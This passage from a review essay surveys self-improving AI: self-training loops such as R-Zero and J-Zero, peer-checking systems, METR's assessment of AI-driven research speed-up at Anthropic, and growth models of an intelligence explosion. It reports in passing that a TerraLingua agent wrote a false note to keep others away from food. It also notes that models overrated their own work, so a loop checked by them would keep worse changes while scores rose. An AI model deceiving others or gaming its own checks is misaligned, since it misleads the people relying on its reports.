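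Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *J-Zero*, found that R-Zero peaked after two rounds and then declined. Their system adds a Judge, a model that scores the Solver's answers, and retrains it along with the Challenger and Solver. The Judge learns from pairs of answers in which one should be better given how the system produced it, because learning from its own scores would reinforce its biases. Some pairs compare the Solver's answer with the Challenger's, since only the Solver trains to answer questions. Others compare an answer assembled from smaller subtasks with one that the Solver wrote in a single attempt.

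An outside model, Claude Opus 4.8, rated the Solver's answers better than the Challenger's in 87.9% of comparisons at first and about 66% later. The assembled answers won only 21.1% of comparisons in the first round, so those pairs initially trained the Judge mostly on the wrong preference. From the fourth round, the assembled answers won more than half, and later about 70 to 80%, because the Solver had become good enough at the subtasks.

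J-Zero kept improving for all ten rounds that Chu and colleagues ran. With a 4-billion-weight model, its average score rose from 44.9 to 54.4 on tests with checkable answers and from 9.6 to 20.8 on open-ended tasks such as creative writing. A version with a fixed Judge improved almost as fast for three rounds, then levelled off and finished at 52.7 and 16.4. Improving the Judge therefore kept the model improving for longer, especially on open-ended tasks.

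Most of J-Zero's gain was already there with the fixed Judge, though, and that Judge came from outside the loop. Another group had already trained it to recognise good answers. Chu and colleagues also tested only models with up to 8 billion weights, so a loop of this kind may behave differently with a much stronger Solver.

Other systems keep the labels accurate by using outside information. Absolute Zero has the model write programming problems and runs the code to get the answers. *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* describes a system that checks a model's description of an image one claim at a time, then uses a program to answer questions about it. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) adds a few human examples to R-Zero's loop and filters out questions that are too easy or too hard.

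Even a small set of correct answers can help. In *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026), the model learns from easy problems with known answers, which make up 10% of the data, and then labels harder ones for itself. Its labels improved over three rounds, while R-Zero's got worse. Part of the difference may be that the problems came from an existing collection, so the loop did not generate harder ones as the model improved. On average across five mathematics tests, the model beat one trained on correct answers to all the problems.

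A loop can also stall when it runs out of new examples. *RemoteZero* (2026) tested self-training on finding things in satellite images. Accuracy on its test set rose from 63.2% after the first round to 71.3% after the sixth, when progress had nearly stopped. Repeatedly doubling the training data kept raising accuracy, so the fixed set of examples seems to have caused much of the plateau.

### How much of this is new skill

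Majority voting can only pick the answer a model already gives most often, so its direct effect is to make existing skills more reliable. A model might still acquire a new skill indirectly, if practice on one kind of problem helps it with another. Huang and colleagues take this view because R-Zero also raised the 8-billion-weight model's score on general tests by 3.81 points after three rounds.

Some of that gain may come simply from teaching the models to finish their reasoning and present an answer properly. R-Zero and J-Zero both start with raw models, and in PostTrainBench a few worked examples more than doubled such models' scores without any training. J-Zero also raised the 4-billion-weight model's score by 11.6 points on a test of following instructions, but by only 6.9 points in mathematics.

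J-Zero's assembled answers offer a more plausible route to new skill. If the Solver can do each step of a problem but not the whole problem at once, training it to match the assembled answer might teach it to do the whole problem at once. To show this, researchers would need problems that the original model never solves in, say, 1,000 single attempts. The published averages don't show whether J-Zero solved any such problems.

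### Writing a lesson into the weights

R-Zero trains a model on thousands of practice questions, but much of what people learn at work comes from a single document or conversation. *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) aims to turn a document into a small set of extra weights almost instantly, so that the model could use the document without having it in the context. A developer can later remove these weights because they are kept separate from the original ones.

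Knowing a document's contents only demonstrates recall. To test skill, researchers could give one copy of a model a textbook to read, put the same textbook into the weights of another copy, and set both copies problems that the book doesn't solve. If they did equally well, changing the weights would have saved only reading time. If the copy with changed weights did better, that would support Byrnes's view that learning in the weights does something that notes can't.

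*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* goes beyond recall, because its model became more accurate on problems it had not seen. For continual learning, these weight edits would also have to accumulate. A clerk learns hundreds of things in six months, and a model's new edit may undo an earlier one. A test would therefore need to make many edits in sequence and keep checking the early lessons as well as the new ones.

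### Models that check one another

*The Ratchet Effect in Silico* (Zhuang, 2025) describes POLIS, a system designed to imitate human cumulative culture. It combines notes with changes to weights, using four small models with 1 to 4 billion weights each. Each round, the models get new problems near the limit of what they can do, and each solves them alone. A solution survives only if every other model accepts it. The models then rank the surviving solutions by qualities such as clarity, and the best go into a shared memory. Once 1,024 solutions have passed, all the models train on them.

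The models' average scores on four tests of mathematics and science rose by 8.8 to 18.9 points. The models also scored 2.9 to 6.5 points higher than the best of six methods in which a model learns without a group. Zhuang then removed one part of the system at a time.

| Version of POLIS | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original models, before training | 41.5 |
| Full system | 54.8 |
| Without shared memory | 49.6 |
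| Without ranking by quality | 47.8 |
| Without changes to weights | 45.5 |
| Without peer checking | 37.8 |

Without peer checking, the models ended up worse than they started. They kept only 4.0 of the 13.3 points when their weights were not changed, compared with 8.1 when they had no shared memory. In this system, training therefore preserved more of what the group had learned than notes did. That may not hold for larger models, which are better at using long notes.

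The strict rule works well if the models make different mistakes. Suppose each of three peers accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. If their errors are independent, all three accept 73% of right answers but only 0.8% of wrong ones. If they all share the same misconceptions, they accept the same 20% of wrong answers, so three peers filter out no more of them than one would. This fits Zhuang's finding that a mixed group improved faster and levelled off at a higher score than groups of similarly sized models.

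Much of the gain may have come from weaker models learning to solve problems that stronger ones already could. The two smallest models gained 15.8 and 18.9 points, while the two largest gained 9.8 and 8.8. But the strongest model, Gemma3-4B, also improved, even though it started ahead of the others on all four tests, so copying a stronger model can't fully explain its gain. It may have become more reliable at things it could already do, or learned methods from models that were weaker overall but better at certain problems.

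The results partly match Thompson and colleagues' image-sorting experiment, in which the better method mostly disappeared when learners couldn't see one another's scores. But those learners still did better than people who worked alone, whereas the models in POLIS got worse without checking. People probably had some protection because they tried the method on the task itself and could see at each comparison whether two images were in the wrong order. The models trained on one another's mistakes without any such test.

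A much simpler simulation shows that it matters whom a learner copies. In Cox and Adams's *A Neural Network model of Cultural Evolution* (2026), each agent is a single artificial neuron that can settle on an easy pattern or a harder one. When 100 agents learned alone, about 70 found the easy pattern and 30 the harder one. When they copied one another at random, all of them ended up with the easy one. But when they learned more from agents that were close to the harder pattern, a single agent with that pattern could spread it to the other 99.

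Cox and Adams built into the simulation the knowledge of who was worth copying. The result shows how powerful such knowledge is, but not how a population could obtain it. In POLIS, this knowledge came from the other models' judgement, which works for mathematics because checking a solution is often easier than finding one.

### Notes that outlive their writers

*TerraLingua* (2026) starts with twenty language-model agents on a grid where they need food to survive but have no task to get better at. None lives longer than 100 steps. They can talk, share or steal energy, have offspring and leave written notes that others can find, edit and extend. Their weights never change, so anything that outlasts an agent has to be kept in the notes or passed from one agent to another.

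In the standard setup, agents wrote notes that built on earlier ones. These included maps of food, plans for sharing energy and rules for working together. The longest chain averaged 175 notes. Some notes were false. For example, one agent tried to keep the others away from the south by writing that food was scarce there.

The researchers ran eight versions of this world, five times each. Four of them show the main differences.

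| Version | Average survival of the population (steps) | Notes per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1,671 | 5.3 |
| Instructions to be creative | 108 | 9.6 |
| Agents see the last 20 steps, not just one | 755 | 2.8 |
| Agents can write notes but not read them | 2,251 | 3.3 |

The creative agents wrote the most but neglected to gather food or have offspring, so their populations soon died out. A longer memory also reduced survival, perhaps because this fairly small model (32 billion weights) handled longer inputs badly. *TerraLingua* concludes that cumulative development "does not follow from scale, intelligence, or creativity alone". The experiment supports this for creativity but provides much less evidence about scale and intelligence, because all eight versions began with 20 agents and used the same language model.

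Another language model judged how new each note was and which earlier notes it had drawn on. Its judgements suggest that agents used one another's work, and the chains of notes building on earlier notes were much shorter when agents couldn't read notes. But a long chain doesn't show that knowledge increased, because agents can keep revising notes without improving them.

Mesoudi and Thornton call culture cumulative only if the changes people pass on improve performance. The wheels in the Lille experiment met that requirement by rolling faster, and POLIS met it with higher test scores. The closest thing to a performance measure in TerraLingua is how long a population lasts, and the populations that couldn't read their predecessors' notes lasted longest.

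## Observation of AI companies and of gaps as they close

Outside researchers usually test improvement loops for hours or days, on small models or on the code around a model. AI companies use their own models throughout their research, month after month, with far more computing power. If AI is greatly speeding up AI research, the effect should show up at these companies first. But observers can't compare a company with an identical one that doesn't use AI, so they have to infer the effect from scores, records and what employees tell them.

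### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed observation so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Between 12 August and 29 October, a small METR team worked at Anthropic, putting in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time employees. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, headcount, AI use and the computing power used to train models. METR is funded by donations, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), and it took no payment for this work, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

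Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR got more access than it had expected. METR didn't try out Anthropic's unreleased models, but it saw their scores and the dates when most employees could start using them. Those dates matter because a model can help with research inside the company before its release, and some models are never released.

Most of the METR team judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A speedup closer to 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

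### Where the factor of two comes from

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI designed to combine scores from many benchmarks into one number per model. In METR's main analysis, scores on Anthropic's version have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, but the index also has no natural unit. Whether going from 50% to 75% on a test is a bigger step than going from 75% to 90% depends on how many tasks one assumes at each level of difficulty. When METR varied its assumptions, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no speed-up, to 2.9. Most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

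Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4, and METR offers two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would exaggerate the later rise. Or other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make their scores a poor measure of Anthropic's progress. Anthropic also improved relatively slowly for a period before late 2025, which makes its later progress look faster by comparison.

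The unreleased models are evidence that the rate at which scores rise has changed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the newer internal models raised an earlier estimate of about 1.7 to 1.9. These models make it harder to believe that scores jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and then went on rising at the old rate, which someone could argue from the public models alone.

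Benchmarks also stop measuring progress once a model solves nearly every task in them, and Anthropic's are getting close to that point. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) describes the same problem in METR's evaluations of public models, whose research skills are becoming harder to measure as those skills improve.

### What readers have to take on trust

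Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could tell readers where a conclusion depended on removed material, but it acknowledged that readers have to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

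Anthropic's reason for the redactions was that the details could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He wrote that AI is speeding up the company's research but "it's hard to say exactly how much". Publishing the redacted evidence might not have settled how much, since METR found that much of it had more than one plausible interpretation.

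Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists further limits of METR's assessment. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. One member of the METR team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also noted that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

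Anthropic's own estimates were close to METR's. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) covers the company's public risk report from August, in which Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was a speedup of just under 2x. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2x. METR calculated 1.97x from one of the private report's leading indicators. This agreement is only weak confirmation, because METR and Anthropic looked at much of the same data.

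The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic has a safety threshold at 2. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, says that Anthropic's policy defines "dramatically accelerated progress" as at least twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. Anthropic said in its stock market filing that it might be about to meet this definition. Cotra, who works at METR but was not involved in the assessment, thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The credible range of 1.3 to 3 is too wide to determine exactly when a company passes 2.

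### AI's share of the speed-up

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. Taken literally, the estimate implies that if Anthropic's pace has risen from 1 to 2, AI supplied 0.8 of the increase, and the pace without AI would be 1.2. AI would then be speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of about 1.7. If the overall speed-up is instead 1.4, the same 80% gives a factor of only 1.3.

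To separate AI's help from added computing power, METR looked at whether training compute had started to grow faster. Steady growth in compute should produce a roughly steady pace of progress, so compute could explain a doubling of the pace only if its growth had sped up. METR saw the internal figures and is confident that faster compute growth was not the cause.

Even with training compute ruled out, new hires, new data, better ideas or AI could explain the speed-up. One Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR thinks that causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025, but that AI had become the main cause by October 2026. Anthropic redacted the reasons for this second judgement, and its staff had no consensus on how much of the speed-up came from AI.

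Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that METR ruled out only one kind of compute. A company also needs compute for experiments before the final training run. If AI lets researchers write the code for ten ideas in the time one used to take, the company has a strong reason to get enough compute to test all ten. One employee told METR that researchers were "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute".

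Tadepalli uses a model in which research progress is proportional to

L^0.55 × C^0.45

where L is research labour, whether human or AI, and C is the compute available for experiments. Suppose AI doubles L and the company doubles C to match. Progress then doubles, whereas doubling only the labour would have raised it 1.46 times and doubling only the compute 1.37 times. Tadepalli therefore splits the credit 55 to 45. Of METR's 80%, AI keeps 44 percentage points and experiment compute gets 36, with the other 20 still unexplained.

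The split between AI and compute depends on how one counts. In this example, AI produces 46% of the gain if we count it as arriving before the extra compute, and 63% if we count it as arriving afterwards. If the company bought the compute only because AI had made it useful, one could credit AI with all of the gain. Tadepalli suggests that METR may have counted this way. However one divides the credit, the method is not cheap, because it needs twice the machines to double the pace.

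Tadepalli infers the growth in experiment compute from Anthropic's incentives, not from figures, and assumes that extra compute always costs the same. But a company that wants more compute may have to take it from paying customers. Tadepalli estimates that AI's share returns to 80% if each doubling of experiment compute makes further compute about 2.5 times as expensive.

### Lines of code and hours of work

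Companies more often publish figures on code. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude writes more than 80% of the code Anthropic merges, meaning the code it accepts into its shared codebase. A typical engineer there now merges about eight times as much code as before AI agents began writing most of it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that the eightfold increase is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures quantity rather than quality.

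Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view that some colleagues dispute, tried to estimate research output from the eightfold figure. If each line of code is as useful as it was before 2025, standard economic models all imply that coding agents have more than doubled an Anthropic researcher's output. But if agents use three times as many lines as a person for the same job, eight times the code is only about 2.7 times the work.

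An AI system can write most of the code without leading the research, which also requires choosing the question, deciding which experiments are worth running and judging what the results mean. METR found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, although researchers described "signs of life" that suggest it may soon. Anthropic's research isn't yet recursive self-improvement in the AI Security Institute's sense, because people still decide much of what to try. But AI has made each attempt quicker. One researcher recalled that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement.

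Employees' estimates of their own speedup are much higher than any estimate of the company's speedup. In informal Slack polls, answered with emoji, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work in October. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already reviewed an Anthropic risk report that relied partly on a staff survey, which it found showed little because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

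The meaning of "12 times faster" is often unclear. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a strict definition, under which AI gives a fourfold speed-up if the company would be just as happy to lose all AI help in exchange for its technical staff doing everything four times as fast, including meetings, reading and thinking. According to the article, it is very unlikely that Anthropic's models had reached that level. An engineer who codes 12 times faster could easily fall short of it, because the rest of their work is no faster.

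Cotra works from the other direction and asks how much faster researchers would need to be for overall progress to double. Progress comes from training compute and better methods. If compute supplied between a third and a half of the old pace and is growing as before, methods have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total. Finding better methods takes labour and experiments. If these count equally and the number of experiments stays on its old trend, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in methods. Allowing for some uncertainty, Cotra gets a range of about 4 to 9 times. Easy ideas also run out sooner at the higher pace, so Cotra's rough figure for today is 10 times, close to the 12 from the polls.

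The match may be a coincidence. If Anthropic increased its experiment compute in step with labour, as Tadepalli supposes, labour would need to be only 2 to 3 times as productive, before accounting for ideas getting harder to find. We can't tell from the polls which case is right, because staff were describing their own work, not how soon the next model would be ready.

Anthropic's figures also show that a large gain on one task can lead to a much smaller gain for the whole company. Anthropic regularly asks new models to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and the unreleased Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. This task is ideal for an improvement loop because every attempt can be checked by timing the code. Over roughly the same period, the pace of Anthropic's overall progress about doubled.

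### From 2.5% to 41.3% in thirteen months

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to more complicated work. Tests based on paid work address this problem more directly.

Mazeika and colleagues (2025) created the *Remote Labor Index* from freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to complete. An AI agent attempts the same project and succeeds if its work is judged at least as good as the professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. When Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, it reported a score of 41.3% for the model at high effort.

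The share of the gap that this closed depends on the human score. If humans score 100%, the best agent went from 97.5 points behind to 58.7 in thirteen months, closing 40% of the gap. But a second professional wouldn't match the first on every project. If a typical professional did so on 60% of projects, AI would have closed about two thirds of the gap. Both rates are fast, and even the slower one would close the rest of the gap in under two years if it held steady.

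The rise was uneven across models. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21% in the same table, roughly half Fable 5.2's score. A single new model could therefore double the score on this test without a comparable improvement in AI as a whole.

Claude improved just as quickly on Anthropic's hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks, where its success rate rose from 26% in late 2025 to 76% six months later.

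### Why no model could do Epoch's work

Epoch AI reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in the same month as Fable 5.2's result. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong tested six recent models on tasks from Epoch's own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre.

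*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round of tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects, in which a model has to gather context and use tools as an employee would. The leading models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned an average of 65% of the available marks. In November, Fable 5.2 earned about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%.

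A model can earn 82% of the marks and still fail every task if passing a task means meeting every requirement. Suppose a report must meet ten requirements to be acceptable, and a model has an independent 82% chance of meeting each one. It would meet all ten only 14% of the time, and if it wrote five such reports, all five would fail in nearly half of cases. With twenty requirements, it would produce an acceptable report about once in fifty attempts. A modest improvement could therefore take a model from no passes to many. If its chance of meeting each requirement rose to 95%, it would meet all ten 60% of the time.

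The two tests also involve different work. A freelance project comes with a description of what the client wants, and the agent has to match one professional's result. At Epoch, part of the job is to decide what is worth finding out and which results matter. Hong found that models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. A score of 41.3% still means the agent's work was worse than the professional's on most projects. A model could get that score by doing well on some kinds of project and badly on others, and still fail at everything on Epoch's list.

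Epoch's results also limit what can be inferred from METR's. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch's benchmark index, but they were 17 points apart on Epoch's own tasks. If two models with nearly the same index score can differ that much at real work, a similar index growing twice as fast doesn't imply that gaps in real work are closing twice as fast. Hong, Burnham and Bye give some reasons for such differences. Benchmarks mostly contain tasks that are easy to grade, people often design them to compare new AI systems with older ones rather than with humans, and developers sometimes train models to do well on them.

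An improvement loop might fix some of the failures that Hong found. For example, a system that relies on its first attempt could make twenty and keep the best. But the models also rated their own work above better work by people. A loop that used such a model as its checker would discard good changes and keep worse ones, and its score would still go up. Epoch needed people to grade this kind of work, and human grading is slow and expensive for a loop that makes hundreds of attempts.

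Neither test measures how well an AI learns a job over months. Epoch's tasks come closer, because they depend on how one organisation works. To measure that gap, someone would have to give an agent the same kind of work for six months and check whether it needs less correction in the sixth month than in the first.

### Why the cause stays hidden

These observations show that some gaps are closing quickly, but not why. A new model usually differs from the last one in several ways at once. Its developer may have used more training compute, bought better data, adopted ideas from its researchers and accepted changes that AI agents found. Any of these could explain why Claude Fable 5.2 did about twice as well as Claude Opus 5.5 on the freelance projects.

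METR's finding about training compute concerns the change in the pace of progress, and does not show that larger training runs have stopped mattering. If compute contributed a third to a half of progress at the old pace and still contributes the same amount each year, it accounts for 17 to 25% of progress at double the pace.

Distinguishing a simple loop from a researcher with a fast assistant is even harder. In the first case, an agent proposes 700 changes, tests them overnight and keeps 20. In the second, a researcher thinks of 20 promising ideas, an agent writes the code for them in a day, and the researcher decides which results to believe. Both could raise the same benchmark score by the same amount. The remarks METR collected mostly describe the second case, with people trying many more ideas than before. They are good evidence that AI can speed up human research, but much weaker evidence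 that a loop could work without the researcher.

A company could estimate how much people and unattended loops each improved its training recipe by recording who proposed and who selected each change. It could then train three small models with the same data and compute. The first would use last year's recipe, the second would use that recipe plus only the changes that people chose, and the third would use that recipe plus only the changes that an unattended loop found. Karpathy could say that 20 changes cut training time by 11% because he had a list of them and measured their effect on one model. At Anthropic, the results would be estimates of algorithmic progress, which are among the kinds of evidence that the company removed from METR's assessment.

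## Growth models and forecasts

METR's measurements cover a past year. To predict the next one, forecasters need a rule for how current progress affects later progress. Most use an equation that economists developed for technology in general. It makes Yudkowsky's old question of how much further improvement each improvement produces precise enough to use in calculations.

Let A be the level of AI software, for instance how much work a system gets done on a fixed set of chips, and let E be the amount of research effort. Leaving out constants, the equation is

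dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here λ is the return to more effort. If λ is 0.5, doubling the pace takes four times the effort, perhaps because researchers duplicate one another's work. The parameter β is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. If β is 1 and effort stays constant, each doubling of A takes twice as long as the one before.

Now suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the company can run twice as many automated researchers, so E grows in proportion to A and the equation becomes

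dA/dt = A^(1+λ−β)

Progress speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if it is smaller. Forecasters usually express this as a ratio, r = λ/β, and ask whether r is above 1.

### Speeding up and slowing down

If β = 1 and r = 1.2, each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the last. If the first takes six months, the second takes 5.2 and the third 4.5. Any number of doublings, including the first, would take no more than about 46 months in total, or 7.7 times as long as the first.

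With r = 0.7, each doubling takes 1.23 times as long as the last (6 months, then 7.4, then 9.1, and so on), so progress keeps slowing but never stops.

It can still be fast for a while. In an example from Forethought, r is 0.7 and the first doubling after full automation takes one month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, which makes the software about 30 times better in under a year. (Each doubling there takes 35% longer than the last, not 23%, because Forethought fixes λ at 1 instead of β.)

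A first doubling in one month would be several times faster than today's pace, but the number of automated researchers could be very large. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In one set of research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing the daily total by the tokens used per run gives 20 million researchers, and the paper allows for ten times more or fewer. The calculation assumes that a system as good as an expert would cost no more to run than current ones.

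At r = 1.2, the equation predicts infinitely good software after 46 months. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone working on these models believes this. There is a limit to how good software can get on a fixed set of chips, and r must fall below 1 as software approaches it, though nobody knows how far away that limit is.

The time each round takes also limits progress. In the example, the first five doublings take 23 months and the sixth takes three, about as long as a large training run can take today. If every later doubling needed a training run of that length, progress would stop accelerating at four doublings a year, a 16-fold annual improvement.

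Ord proves more generally that if each round of improvement must take at least some minimum time, only finitely many rounds fit into any period, so the software can't become infinitely good by a fixed date. Growth could still be faster than exponential if each round brought a larger gain than the last. Forethought adds that developers can shorten the rounds. If training became 30 times more efficient, they could cut each run to a third of its length and use the remaining tenfold gain for a larger model. Ord expects such savings to run out eventually.

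### Where the estimates of r come from

Before AI does all the research, researchers can estimate r by comparing past improvements in software with the growth of total human research effort. If efficiency doubled three times while total effort doubled twice, r was about 1.5. Forethought collects several estimates that Epoch AI made this way, mostly measuring effort by the number of researchers in a field.

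| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (use of training data) | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |

Forethought considers image recognition the most relevant of these to advanced AI, and its 90% range is 0.8 to 2.4. The figures leave out entirely new abilities and improvements made after a model's main training, such as better agent scaffolds. Forethought thinks each omission could double r, which gives a range of about 1 to 4. It then lowers the range to about 0.5 to 2 because the historical gains came as researchers got more chips every year, while the model holds the number of chips fixed.

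The value 1 is the geometric midpoint of that final range. The adjustments are also judgements, and they are larger than the distance between most of the estimates and 1. A commenter on another paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, worried that people would mistake formal presentation for evidence. Forethought acknowledges that nobody can be confident either way.

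Chan and colleagues, two of whom wrote the Forethought paper, cite newer estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill. The central values for three areas of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but only one of the three 90% intervals excludes values below 1. Averaging the central values gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. If software efficiency initially doubles every 4.5 months, progress reaches ten times today's pace after about 17 months.

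A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace. Economists usually assume that it less than doubles it, because people get in one another's way. If λ is 1 and r is unchanged, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months. The ratio r determines whether progress accelerates, but the difference between λ and β determines how quickly it accelerates.

The estimates could be wrong in either direction. Some new methods, such as the transformer, the network design behind current language models, help mainly at large scale. Researchers may have credited software with gains that depended on more computing power, which would make r too high. Leaving out improvements made after training would make r too low. Most studies also measure how efficiently developers can train a model, while the number of automated researchers depends on how efficiently they can run one.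 Chan and colleagues list these problems and add that economists have tested such equations on growth of a few per cent a year, far below the rates in these forecasts.

### Whether experiments need more chips

The equation with E proportional to A has no separate term for computing power, but an idea in machine learning is usually worth little until someone has tested it, and testing takes computing power. If a company has a million automated researchers and the same chips as before, most of the researchers may be waiting for an experiment to run.

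How much a shortage of computing power would limit AI research depends on how easily thought can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this with the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power, σ. If σ is above 1, enough extra labour can make up for the shortage. If it is below 1, the fixed supply of computing power caps research effort. Progress could then accelerate only if each discovery made the next one easier, in which case human researchers could have set off an intelligence explosion without AI.

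One study looked at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to salaries over this period, so the researchers could measure how strongly the companies shifted from people to chips. They estimated an elasticity of substitution (σ) between labour and computing power of 2.58, which suggests that labour can replace computing power fairly easily.

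Counting experiments instead of chips reversed the answer. Chips got cheaper, but models grew so much that an experiment near the size of the latest model became more expensive, even relative to salaries. The estimate of σ was now −0.10. σ can't be negative in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

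Neither number deserves much confidence. Both rest on only 27 observations, one per company per year, and the companies don't publish how much computing power they use for research. Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of what they used for training, based on a 2024 news report about OpenAI, so the number of large experiments a company could run never changes in their data, even though the second version is about that quantity.

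The disagreement is about how large a useful experiment has to be. Forethought argues that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs, so a researcher might one day train a model the size of GPT-3 on a laptop. But by then the best models will be far larger than GPT-3. If a test is informative only near the size of the best model, a company that uses more efficient software to train a larger best model will also need larger test models, so the number of tests it can run stays the same.

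There is some evidence that small tests are enough. OpenAI predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Automated researchers could also save computing power by finding bugs before an experiment starts, stopping it once the result is clear, or working on agent scaffolds, which need little training. But the transformer's advantage was relatively small at low computing power, so a company that tested it only on small models might have underrated it.

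Anthropic's recent speed-up is weak evidence about how much computing power limits progress. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) notes that the pace of progress there roughly doubled although training compute didn't grow any faster than before. Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's paper, takes this as evidence against the most extreme view, in which extra labour hardly helps at all. That evidence is weaker if Anthropic also bought more computing power for experiments, as Tadepalli suspects. The speed-up doesn't test the more moderate view that computing power will limit progress to several times today's pace.

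### The work that stays slow

A similar objection applies to any part of research that AI can't speed up, such as waiting for a training run, choosing a direction or getting permission to use a data centre. Suppose a project takes 100 hours and AI can't help with 20 of them. If AI does the other 80 hours' work ten times as fast, the project takes 28 hours, which is about 3.6 times as fast overall. Even if AI does that work instantly, the project still takes 20 hours, so the overall speedup is at most fivefold.

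This arithmetic assumes that every project needs the same amount of the slow work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a more general ceiling on research capacity:

L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

L is human labour, α is the share of tasks that AI can do, and σ now describes how well one research task can replace another. With α at 80%, the ceiling is five times what people could do alone if σ is 0, as before, and 25 times if σ is 0.5. The higher figure would apply if a company could partly make up for scarce human judgement with plentiful automated work, such as by testing fifty ideas because nobody has time to choose the best five.

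The limit also rises as AI takes over more tasks. At σ = 0, cutting the slow share from 20% to 10% doubles the limit from five to ten. The objection is therefore strong against the claim that partial automation is enough for an explosion, but weaker against a forecast in which the remaining tasks are also automated quickly. Chan and colleagues cite a model in which fast enough automation of both software and hardware research overcomes such bottlenecks, but they know of no data on which tasks will stay hard to automate.

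Anthropic reports the share of its research work that AI completes with only high-level supervision. According to Chan and colleagues, this share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Eliminating 26% of the work would make research only 1.35 times as fast. If AI has sped up Anthropic's progress by more than that, much of the gain must have come from helping people do their remaining work faster.

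### Forecasts for 2027

Based on METR's assessment, Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if acceleration compounds, with each speed-up leading to a further one. Cotra calls this compounding a reasonable default expectation.

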